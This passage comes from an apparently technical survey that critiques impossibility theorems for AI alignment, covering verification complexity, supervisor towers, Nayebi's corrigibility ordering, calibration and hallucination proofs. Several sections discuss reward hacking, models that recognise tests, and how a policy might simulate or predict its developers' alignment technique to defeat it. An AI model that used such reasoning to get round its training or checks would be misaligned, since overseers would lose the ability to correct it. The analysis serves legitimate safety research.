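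This arrangement also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to prove that the certifier is sound; its builders must establish or assume that. However, the gate will reject some safe versions, since no computably enumerable list of sound certifiers approves every safe program. Gumbau Mezquita similarly points out that systems that must prove an action safe before taking it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long or complex for the verifier. A gate may therefore slow or stop a system's improvement, but neither outcome makes the system unsafe.

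### The regress of supervisors

The same theorem underlies Gumbau Mezquita's argument against towers of AI systems in which each system supervises the one below. He assumes that every supervisor can run any program and modifies itself by a rule that meets his hypotheses. Adding another supervisor then repeats the problem one level up, and the top system in any finite tower has no supervisor.

He defends only part of these assumptions. He argues that a supervisor must be able to run any program to follow everything the supervised system might do, but that does not mean it must modify itself. The interpreter described above can run any program without changing its own code. The theorem does not cover a tower with a fixed program at the top.

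The proof's hypotheses also don't match its conclusion, because they concern whether a supervisor's own behaviour is acceptable, while the conclusion concerns whether it correctly judges the system below it. A supervisor could give wrong verdicts and still behave harmlessly in every other respect. The proof would need to assume that self-modification can spoil correct judgement. The same objection as before would then apply, since builders may be able to choose a rule that doesn't spoil it.

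The regress shows that adding supervisors cannot remove the need to trust something, but that thing can be much simpler than the systems below it. Someone can read a short proof checker line by line, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

### Limits from the number of values

All these arguments assume that a system's builders know what counts as harmful. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) argues that the barrier lies in communicating what people want. In his model, a group of N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, then exchange messages and update them. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores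 end up within a small distance ε of each other with high probability.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M N² log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. A device that solved the halting problem would not remove this obstacle, though it would remove the one in Rice's theorem.

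Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. His formula supports this only if the number of values is astronomically large. For one person, one AI, a million objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 27 million bits, or roughly three megabytes, up to a constant factor. The difficult case in his paper has about as many objectives as there are states of the world, which can be exponentially many. The theorem does not show whether human values divide into that many objectives.

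The number of states, D, is a second barrier. For a broad class of methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually, the bound also grows in proportion to D. Agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and Nayebi constructs a case in which they need a number of samples exponential in D because their beliefs differ about something very rare.

From this he infers that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well in ways its designers did not intend, is "globally inevitable". The result shows that sampling will miss some rare states, but not that an AI must misbehave in them, and a proof about a system's code can cover states that nobody has sampled. Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe to agree on one objective, even with loose tolerances. But this number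 comes from an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement must take that many steps.

His practical advice is to align AI with fewer values. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of this paper and a second one, Nayebi points out that a coding agent needs to write working, well-documented code and does not need to solve morality. For wider use he proposes corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI or shut it down. His version has five goals in strict order of priority:

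1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large side effects.
5. Do the task.

No gain on a lower-priority goal can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. An AI with a single unrestricted score, by contrast, might sacrifice the off switch for better performance.

A commenter on the summary doubted that such a ranking would work in practice. An agent is almost never certain about the effects of its actions, so it might always find tiny improvements to make on its top priority and never reach the others. Nayebi answered that the top four goals are tests of the current step and require no long-range predictions. For example, waiting for approval fully satisfies the first goal. The commenter accepted this for the formal model but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that treated the goals that way.

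Nayebi also shows that no algorithm can verify corrigibility for an arbitrary agent that someone may have hacked. A randomised algorithm can verify it in polynomial time over a fixed, finite number of steps, so he recommends frequent short checks. However, a system could pass a check on its next 1,000 steps and arrive in a position where every possible next step does harm. The checks would have to ensure that the system can always stop safely.

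### Proof and probability

Some critics of impossibility arguments think the search for proof is irrelevant. In online discussions, they argue that even if a theorem showed that alignment can't be proved, developers could still be 99.9% sure of it, and few would hold back because of the remaining 0.1%. Others reply that an AI that is only probably aligned could be a time bomb with an unknown trigger.

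Brcic and Yampolskiy take a position between these views, holding that the limits of deduction rule out complete certainty but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They then ask, "how much is enough?", and compare the question to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an enormous loss may outweigh everything else. Their survey adds that certainty is also unattainable because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. This is a stronger reason than undecidability, because even the proof for an output check relies on assumptions about harm and hardware that only evidence can support.

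The figure of 99.9% might be a developer's confidence that a system will never fail, in which case the chance of any failure is 0.1%, however often people use the system. It might instead be the success rate for each use. Then, if failures are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure is about 37%.

Großmann's argument against settling for approximate alignment is mainly about the second meaning. Even if a system fails only once in a million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent uses is 63%. He adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure widely, and that competition may favour systems that perform better but are less aligned.

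Self-modification raises the same issue, since each change is another chance to go wrong. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that an impossibility proof would have to rule out a low total probability of failure over many rounds of change. A low total is at least mathematically possible. For example, if the chance of failure is at most 0.05% in the first round and halves in each later round, the total never exceeds 0.1%, even over infinitely many rounds. A constant risk per round would not keep the total low. Proofs may help because they can remove the separate risk from each change, leaving the shared risk that the proof system or its assumptions are wrong.

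Another objection is that restricting the class of programs replaces one difficulty with another. Developers may need to prove the safety of just one program, but that program has to be safe in an open-ended world, so they need a model of the world and a list of everything that counts as harm. Großmann makes this objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. In one of his examples, an AI gives a drug company seemingly harmless help with improving the way two proteins bind. The same help would be dangerous if a new pathogen later turned out to rely on a similar interaction.

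Proving a system safe moves the difficulty to the world model and the list of harms, but no diagonal argument shows that the model must be wrong or the list incomplete. People can test a model, find mistakes and correct them, though perhaps not before a mistake has done damage. How far to rely on such a guarantee is therefore a practical judgement, which will differ between a program that sorts photographs and one that controls a laboratory.

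Großmann calls alignment "neither solvable nor sufficient" in his title, but his argument is more limited. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, and denies only that they can guarantee alignment across open-ended ones. He also argues that human values don't provide a single, stable target, partly because AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. And even well-aligned systems could do harm together, for example by making it so easy to file applications or public comments that institutions are overwhelmed. He concludes that safety requires continual work after deployment to watch for harmful effects, hold those who deploy AI accountable, and prepare developers and institutions to respond quickly.

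## Finite networks and the cost of a diagonal policy

The diagonal arguments that succeed, against certifiers and against perfect repair, allow a policy to be any program, with unlimited memory and inputs of any length. A neural network on a real computer, however, has a fixed number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stores each one in a fixed number of bits, and reads inputs only up to a fixed length.

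### Counting the settings

Take a network with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each. One setting of the network is a string of 1.12 × 10^11 bits, so the policy space contains at most

2^(1.12 × 10^11)

policies. This number has about 34 billion digits, but it is finite.

In a finite policy space, requiring the list of techniques to be countable excludes nothing. A technique that turns settings into settings has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, so even an endless list of techniques contains only finitely many that differ in their effects. Cantor's construction also needs a different input for each row of the table, and there may not be enough. If the network reads L bits, the table has 2^L columns. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) from a vocabulary of 100,000, L is about 17,000. The table can have as many as 2^(1.12 × 10^11)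 rows, so the diagonal can end long before the last row, and the flipped row may appear further down.

A single pass through such a network always ends, so every policy in the space is total. A program can decide whether a setting is safe by running the network with that setting on all 2^L inputs and checking each output. This certifier is sound and complete for the network. The list theorem for certifiers still holds, but its diagonal policy is a program outside this policy space. The limit on repair also no longer applies, because the fixed input length provides the deadline that perfect repair needs.

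In practice the search is too large to complete. With 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, while Yao puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10^80. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, which has around 10^44 positions. A program could in principle work out the best move in every position, but no computer could finish doing so.

Decidability is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it means only that a correct program exists. In the earlier example, a coding assistant's program is harmful if it would ever print a 1. If each program is limited to 1,000 characters, there are finitely many programs, so some finite table gives the right verdict on each. But no single method can produce a correct table for every length limit, since that would solve the printing problem.

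Melo and colleagues argue that checking a computer takes a much bigger computer, which takes an even bigger one to check, and so on without end. However, a machine that checks a network by exhaustive search needs room only for the network and an L-bit counter, though it takes 2^L times as long as a single run. A proof about the network's structure can avoid the search altogether, for instance by showing that the last step clips every output to a safe range.

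### Loops, tools and external memory

A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not Turing-complete in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires, because they have finite precision and a fixed context window, the stretch of text that a model can read at once. For those models Agarwal relies on NP-hardness, which concerns the time a check takes, and applies Rice's theorem only to transformers in a Turing-complete regime. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.)

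It is debatable whether any single transformer is in such a regime. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can simulate any program if its context window is long enough. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object that a transformer whose window grows with the input is a family of models, whereas a company deploys one model with one window. They study a fixed transformer together with its context manager, the surrounding software that determines what the model reads at each step.

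The computing power of the whole system then depends heavily on the context manager. One kind replaces old text with a short summary, as coding assistants do when a conversation gets long. Another drops the first token at each step and appends the newest one, so the text serves as a memory as long as the original input. A third lets the model run Python programs, which makes the system Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Cui and colleagues work out how much memory the first two provide, and the answers to the safety questions follow from that.

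| Context manager | Working memory | Does a given run end? | Is the system safe on inputs of every length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises old text | Constant | Decidable | Decidable |
| Appends to a moving text | Proportional to the input | Decidable | Undecidable in general |
| Runs Python with unlimited memory | Unlimited | Undecidable in general | Undecidable in general |

A system with constant memory must enter the same memory state twice while reading a very long input. Cutting out the part of the input between those two moments does not change what happens afterwards. So if the system ever does harm, it does so on some fairly short input, and a program can check for harm by testing only finitely many inputs.

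If a system's memory is proportional to the length of its input, each run still either ends or repeats an earlier state and loops forever. But the system can take as input a program M followed by n blank symbols, run M in the available space, and do harm if M halts. Deciding whether the system is safe for every n would solve the halting problem, as with the policies that run M for n steps.

An agent calls its model in a loop, keeps notes in files and uses tools, so it resembles the last two rows more than it resembles a single pass through a network. Its computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is strictly speaking decidable, but there are again far too many memory states to search. Even this limit on memory no longer holds if the agent can rent more storage. For such a system, a theorem about arbitrary programs is a more realistic guide than a count of the network's settings.

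### Checking every input is coNP-complete

For one network of fixed size, a finite table could give the answer to every safety question instantly. Complexity theory therefore deals with how the time for a check grows as networks and their inputs grow. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. The complete problems in each class are the hardest, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

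Yao proves that verifying safety is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because every unsafe policy has an input that produces a harmful output, and running the policy on that input confirms that it is unsafe. To show that the problem is as hard as any in coNP, Yao uses TAUTOLOGY, the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for all truth values of its variables. Given a formula φ with m variables, Yao builds a policy that reads m bits as truth values and gives a harmless output if they make φ true and a harmful one if they make it false. This policy is safe exactly when φ is a tautology, so a fast safety verifier would give a fast algorithm for TAUTOLOGY.

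For example, "p or q" is false only when both variables are false, so its policy does harm on one input in four. In general, a formula that is not a tautology fails on at least one of its 2^m inputs, so the error is at least 2^-m. Yao concludes that checking remains coNP-complete for any error tolerance below 2^-m.

Yao also claims that a tolerance of 10^-9 falls inside this hard range for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof covers that tolerance only when m is at most 29, because 2^-30 is less than 10^-9. A computer can then try every input, since there are at most 2^29, or about 540 million.

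Another construction does make it hard to check a fixed tolerance. Let the inputs have m + 1 bits, let ε be a tolerance below one half, and let K be the largest number of harmful inputs that ε permits. The policy is harmful on exactly K of the inputs that begin with 1, and on an input that begins with 0 it is harmful exactly when φ is false on the remaining m bits. One more harmful input would exceed the tolerance, so the policy stays within it if and only if φ is a tautology.

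The problem is this hard only if the tester must detect a difference of one input. A tester who only needs to distinguish an error rate of at most one in a billion from a rate of at least two in a billion can run the policy on 50 billion random inputs and count the harmful outputs. The expected count is at most 50 in the first case and at least 100 in the second, however large m is.

Random tests measure how often a policy fails on average, which Yao argues is the wrong standard for powerful AI. A capable system with bad aims would look for the rare inputs on which it can do harm, and one disaster could be enough. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but it doesn't show that every network is hard to check. A coNP-completeness proof concerns the worst case across networks rather than inputs. It shows that, for any given verifier, some networks are hard to check unless every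 problem in coNP has a fast algorithm, but developers may never build those networks.

### Hardness for ReLU networks

Agarwal draws on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues about networks of ReLU units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They showed that it is NP-complete to determine whether any input in a bounded region makes the network's output violate a linear condition. Yao's problem is the complement, which is to determine whether no bad input exists.

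A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It encodes 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and four ReLU units for each clause:

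- Three units each add 1/3 to the output if their part of the clause is true.
- The fourth unit subtracts 1/3 for every true part after the first.

A clause with two true parts thus contributes 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Every true clause contributes 1/3 and every false one contributes 0. With c clauses, the output can reach c/3 only if some choice of truth values makes them all true. Allowing inputs strictly between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, as Soltanalian proves. A verifier that can tell whether the output always stays below c/3 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

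Soltanalian adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2^-11 to every parameter and shows that the problem stays hard, so the difficulty does not depend on the networks' exact weights. With this noise, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP.

The proof uses formulas in which either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth of them always fail. The gap between the outputs in these two cases grows in proportion to c, and the chance that the noise changes the verdict is at most e^(−c/8). Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and notes that verification competitions show steady progress and that benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty.

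Melo and colleagues suggest checking real networks one linear region at a time, as one could for Agarwal's network of 32 hidden units. But Agarwal notes that the number of regions can grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness and coNP-completeness do not determine how long a check must take, so researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, for some constant a > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(an) steps.

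OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow sets out the result on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula, the new algorithm takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where O hides a constant multiple. The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so for large enough n it drops below an for any fixed a. The strong version of the hypothesis falls as well, because it implies the ordinary one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and both results have machine-checked proofs in Lean.

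Arguments that verifying safety takes exponential time in the size of the formula can no longer assume ETH. The same problem affects published lower bounds for network verification. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses ETH to show that one algorithm for checking whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output is nearly optimal. That conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow stresses for consequences of ETH in general, but it now needs a different proof.

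Yao's coNP-completeness theorem holds whether or not ETH is true, because its proof only converts one problem into another. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, remains open. If the answer is no, no polynomial-time verifier can be right about all networks, even if ETH is false.

The algorithm also helps little with other problems in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum or Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Large networks raise a similar difficulty. Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that if a program can solve a problem by guessing an answer and checking it within T steps, an ordinary program can solve it in time slightly less than exponential in T. The search for a harmful input has this form, with T at least the time for one run of the network. But one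 run of a network with 7 billion parameters takes more than 10^10 steps, while there are only about 2^17,000 possible 1,000-token prompts. Trying every prompt, though impossible in practice, would be far faster than the general method.

Even for 3-SAT, the new algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two versions only does exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. In a later post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for solving such problems.

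### All finite structures at once

Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability still arises for finite systems because, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can list exactly the statements true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can describe a piece of hardware or the steps of a computation.

To prove it, take any program M and write a statement that describes a completed run of M. The statement specifies a grid of times and memory cells, the starting state, the rule for each step and a time at which M halts. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A program that listed every statement true in all finite structures could therefore be used to list the programs that never halt, which is impossible.

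The theorem applies only when there is no limit on the size of the structures. With any fixed limit, there are only finitely many essentially different structures, and a program can search them all. Gumbau Mezquita grants that one fixed structure is decidable, and relies on self-modification to reach all the others. A network that rewrites its own 7 billion parameters cannot reach them, because every rewrite is another of its 2^(1.12 × 10^11) settings. His argument applies only to a system that can keep acquiring hardware without limit. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all statements. Particular statements can still be proved, such as that clipping keeps outputs between 0 and 1 in networks of every size.

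Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking one fixed structure can be infeasible. He uses a logic whose specifications correspond to PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. He concludes that if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. This does not follow, because a difference would only rule out polynomial time for the hardest problems in PSPACE, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, including that of the new 3-SAT algorithm. The correspondence also applies to a fixed specification as the structures grow, so it gives no running time for a single structure. The number of possible prompts better supports his point.

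### The cost of simulating a technique

Yao's diagonal policy runs each alignment technique and reacts to the result. If the technique is a method of training, this takes an enormous amount of computation. The following numbers are illustrative. A model with 7 billion parameters spends about 1.4 × 10^10 operations on each token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Suppose that the training run takes 10^21 operations. Replaying it inside the model would then take about

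10^21 / (1.4 × 10^10) ≈ 7 × 10^10 tokens.

At 100 tokens per second, the replay lasts about 23 years, even if every operation in the model contributes to it. A model that worked through the arithmetic in text, at one operation per token, would need 10^21 tokens and about 300 billion years. It would also need to store its results, and writing out 1.12 × 10^11 bits of parameters just once takes over 6 billion tokens, thousands of times the capacity of a million-token context window.

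A policy that applies the technique to itself needs even more computation. Training runs the policy on many examples, and if the policy replays its training before every answer, each of those runs contains another complete replay. No run of limited length can contain itself, and the same limit applies to the diagonal policy against the timed output check.

Techniques that take little compute are easier targets for a diagonal policy. A model that writes up to a million tokens before it answers can perform about 1.4 × 10^16 operations, which is in principle more than enough to simulate a keyword filter or a small classifier that reads one reply. An agent with tools can go further, because it does not have to do the arithmetic in its own tokens. A processor that performs 10^15 operations per second would finish the whole training run in about 12 days, if the agent could get access to one and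 wait that long.

A model might also predict what a technique will do without simulating it. Anyone who has read a description of the replacing technique knows what it returns, however long it takes to run. A model could also learn from published research that a certain kind of training changes its replies to openly dangerous requests but has little effect on the rest. Models that recognise tests use a similar shortcut, since they react to signs of a test without working out what the testers will do next. Rough predictions are not enough for a diagonal proof, which needs the exact result for every technique on the list, but a harmful policy may need only a good guess about the one technique its developers use.

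## The same construction in theories of prediction and learning

A diagonal policy has to work out what a technique will do before acting against it. This is much easier in prediction, where a forecast comes before each outcome, so an opponent only has to pick the other outcome. Philosophers and statisticians have studied such constructions since the 1960s. Some of the limits they found still hold, but one disappeared when a premise changed.

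### Putnam's argument against a universal method

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. A predictor reads the symbols so far and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no predictor of this kind is universal. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to define by formal rules how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, analyses the argument and defends its conclusion. In its simplest form, it asks a universal method to meet two conditions:

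- If some program generates the sequence, the method's probability for the correct next symbol eventually rises above one half and stays there.
- The method is itself computable.

No computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor that gives its probabilities as exact fractions, a program can build a sequence on which it fails. At each step, the program runs the predictor on the symbols so far and chooses a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half.

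A majority-vote predictor makes a simple victim. It predicts whichever symbol has occurred more often so far, and 0 if there is a tie.

| Step | Symbols so far | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |

All six predictions are wrong, and so is every later one. The sequence alternates, so a predictor that starts with 1 and then always predicts a change gets every symbol right. That predictor is wrong at every step on the sequence 0, 0, 0 and so on, which the majority vote predicts perfectly. No sequence can make both predictors wrong at every step, because their first predictions differ.

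Carnap replied that a method need only detect laws of finite span, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. This excludes Putnam's example of a pattern that singles out the prime-numbered positions. Carnap thought that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, and that an adequate account of those methods therefore had to cover it.

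The restriction does not help the majority vote, since the alternating sequence has finite span, but it does make a better predictor possible. A program can list every deterministic law of finite span, together with its starting symbols, and predict by the first law on the list that fits the symbols so far. If the sequence follows the 500th law, the predictor makes at most 499 mistakes, one for each wrong law it discards. Putnam's construction still produces a bad sequence for this predictor, but that sequence follows no law of finite span.

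Putnam believed that scientists already had a method without the defect. In his account, they use the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data, so if anyone proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg, following earlier work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. Turing's argument shows that no program can supply all the computable sequences. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the method is just another computable predictor.

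The same limit applies to Bayesian methods, which start with a list of hypotheses and a weight for each. For every computable pattern, there is a computable Bayesian method that detects it, but no single computable method detects them all.

### Combining a list of predictors

Anyone can combine a list of predictors into a single predictor that does almost as well as the best of them on every sequence, which may not be possible with a list of alignment techniques.

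Predictions here are usually scored by log loss, which is −ln p when the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. A combination of N predictors starts with a weight of 1/N on each and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each symbol, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

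Let Pᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to a whole sequence x, found by multiplying its probabilities for the successive symbols. The updating rule makes the mixture's probability M(x) the plain average of these numbers. Therefore

M(x) = (P₁(x) + … + P_N(x)) / N ≥ Pᵢ(x) / N.

Taking −ln of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most ln N. For ten predictors this is about 2.3, regardless of the sequence's length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the general version, in which the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with starting weight w by at most −ln w.

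Suppose one of ten predictors always gives the correct next symbol a probability of one, while the other nine always give each symbol a probability of one half. The mixture's total loss is 0.60 after one symbol, 2.05 after five and 2.29 after ten, and it never exceeds 2.31. By the tenth symbol, the perfect predictor has 99% of the weight.

The guarantee is useful only if some predictor on the list does well. The mixture is itself a computable predictor, so there is a sequence on which it loses at least 0.69 per symbol. After 1,000 symbols of that sequence, it has lost at least 693. Its total loss is never more than 2.3 above that of any of the ten predictors, so each of them has lost at least 690. Giving each symbol a probability of one half would lose 693, so none of the ten does much better than guessing.

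A single sequence can thus defeat a whole list of predictors, meaning that none of them does appreciably better than a coin toss. Yao claimed a similar result for alignment techniques. The proof works for predictors because every computable predictor, including one that combines the whole list, has a sequence it predicts badly. Alignment techniques differ because no policy defeats the replacing technique.

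The mixture also works for an infinite list of predictors, with weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as long as a program can produce the list. The computable predictors are countable, so a mixture of all of them exists mathematically and detects every computable pattern. But this mixture is not computable. If it were, Putnam's construction would give a computable sequence on which its loss grew without limit, while a predictor that computed the sequence would lose nothing.

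Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and Leonid Levin a few years later tried to get around this by enlarging the class to include programs that may stop producing output partway through a sequence. A program can list this larger class, and a mixture of everything in the class also belongs to it. A program can also compute increasingly accurate lower bounds on the probability that the mixture assigns to a whole sequence.

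A prediction, however, is the ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate these ratios from below in the same way. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but they may move away from it before they come closer. A user has to stop somewhere, and if a computable rule decides when, the result is a computable predictor with its own bad sequence. Sterkenburg also shows that allowing less and less computable methods does not help, because a diagonal argument works at each level of computability, and concludes that no universal prediction method exists.

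### Calibration and randomised forecasts

A limit on weather forecasting turned out to be less durable. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. A. P. Dawid showed in 1982 that forecasters who update their probabilities consistently must expect to be calibrated. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that no such forecaster is calibrated for every possible pattern of weather. In Oakes's construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. For example, it is 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%.

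*Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) credits a simpler, deterministic version to Oakes and Dawid. In this version, it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is 50% or less, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

The construction works only if the forecast is known before the weather is chosen. A deterministic forecaster cannot prevent this, because anyone with the method and the past data can compute today's forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which wins if the forecaster may not randomise. They prove that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated whatever the weather. Nature may know the method and all past forecasts, but it must choose today's weather before the forecaster makes today's random draw.

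Randomizing helps because Nature must choose the weather without knowing the forecast. Suppose a forecaster tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to announce a 49% or a 51% chance of rain. In the long run, the share of rainy days is about the same after either forecast. If this share is near one half, both forecasts are nearly calibrated. If Nature makes it rain on 80% of days, the forecaster can see this in the records and raise both numbers. The hard part of the theorem is finding an adjustment rule that works against every strategy Nature could use.

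Randomizing helps the forecaster only if Nature chooses the outcome before seeing the number drawn. Otherwise, as *Faster online calibration without randomization* points out, Nature can use the same diagonal construction against that number.

Calibration is also a weak standard. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of weather that alternates between rain and no rain, the same pattern that defeated the majority vote. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% to match the weather is calibrated, with an average squared error of 0, but so is one who announces 50% every day, with an average squared error of 0.25. Randomisation removed the limit on calibration but did not produce a universal predictor. A predictor that tosses a coin gets about half the symbols right against an opponent who must choose each symbol before the toss, which avoids Putnam's worst case without detecting any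 pattern.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

The closest use of a diagonal argument in AI concerns hallucination, when a language model produces a plausible but false answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no training can eliminate it. They treat a trained model as a program that returns an output string for every input string, and they represent the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to each string. Training on more and more correct examples produces a series of versions of the model, and the model hallucinates if every version gives at least one answer that differs from f.

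Suppose a program lists some models. It can then list all versions of all of them as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the possible questions, and let the correct answer to sₖ be a string f(sₖ) that differs from all the answers that h₁ to hₖ give to sₖ. Version hₖ is then wrong about sₖ and every later question. So every version of every listed model hallucinates on infinitely many questions under the same computable truth f.

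This proof has no gap like the one in Yao's, because it defines hallucination as differing from f and constructs f to differ from every listed model. But nothing in the theorem makes f, which it treats as the truth, resemble the real facts. If a model names Paris as the capital of France, f might give the correct answer as "Parit".

Xu and colleagues' theorem supports the claim that no model that learns only from examples can be a general problem solver, if that means learning every computable function. They draw a broader conclusion, that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world, because their formal world is part of it.

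An appendix to their paper contains a positive theorem. For any list of computable truths that a program can produce, one model can learn any truth on the list without error from finitely many examples. It could do this by using the first truth on the list that fits the examples so far, as Putnam's scientists do with hypotheses. The examples alone may not show when the model has finished learning, because a later truth might fit them equally well.

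Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a model with an outside source of knowledge, such as a database. The exemption holds if the source contains information about f, because nobody can build f afterwards to contradict the model's answers. It does not cover a calculator, because a calculator is a fixed program and the construction can treat it and the model as one larger model.

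They also say that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. This departs from their own definition, under which "I don't know" is an error whenever f gives another answer. If refusals don't count as errors, a model can avoid hallucinating by withholding answers, just as a sound certifier avoids mistakes, but this again makes it less useful.

Their experiments show a different kind of failure. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they asked five models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama, to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. All five failed at length seven, where the full list has only 128 strings. A short program can produce that list, so the diagonal argument does not explain the failure.

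Two papers from 2025 repeat the argument in other forms. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* extends it to models that give probabilities to many answers, by counting each listed model's most probable answer to one question as wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* applies it to all computable models at once. Its proof starts from the fact that these models are countable and then treats the numbering as computable, which does not follow, because no program can list exactly the programs that always finish. In any case, the conclusion would be false if the truth had to be computable, because a program that computes the truth would itself be a model that never hallucinates.

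### The reply from probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give a correct theorem about all computable models by not requiring the truth to be computable. The theorem states that, for some assignment of acceptable answers to questions, every computable model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that this has little bearing on how often a model is wrong.

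An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If the number n comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, there are infinitely many numbers above 20, but together they come up about once in a million draws. Suzuki and colleagues show that a suitable training method can push the probability of hallucination as low as anyone likes, whatever the truth is, under three conditions:

- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
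- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- There is enough training data.

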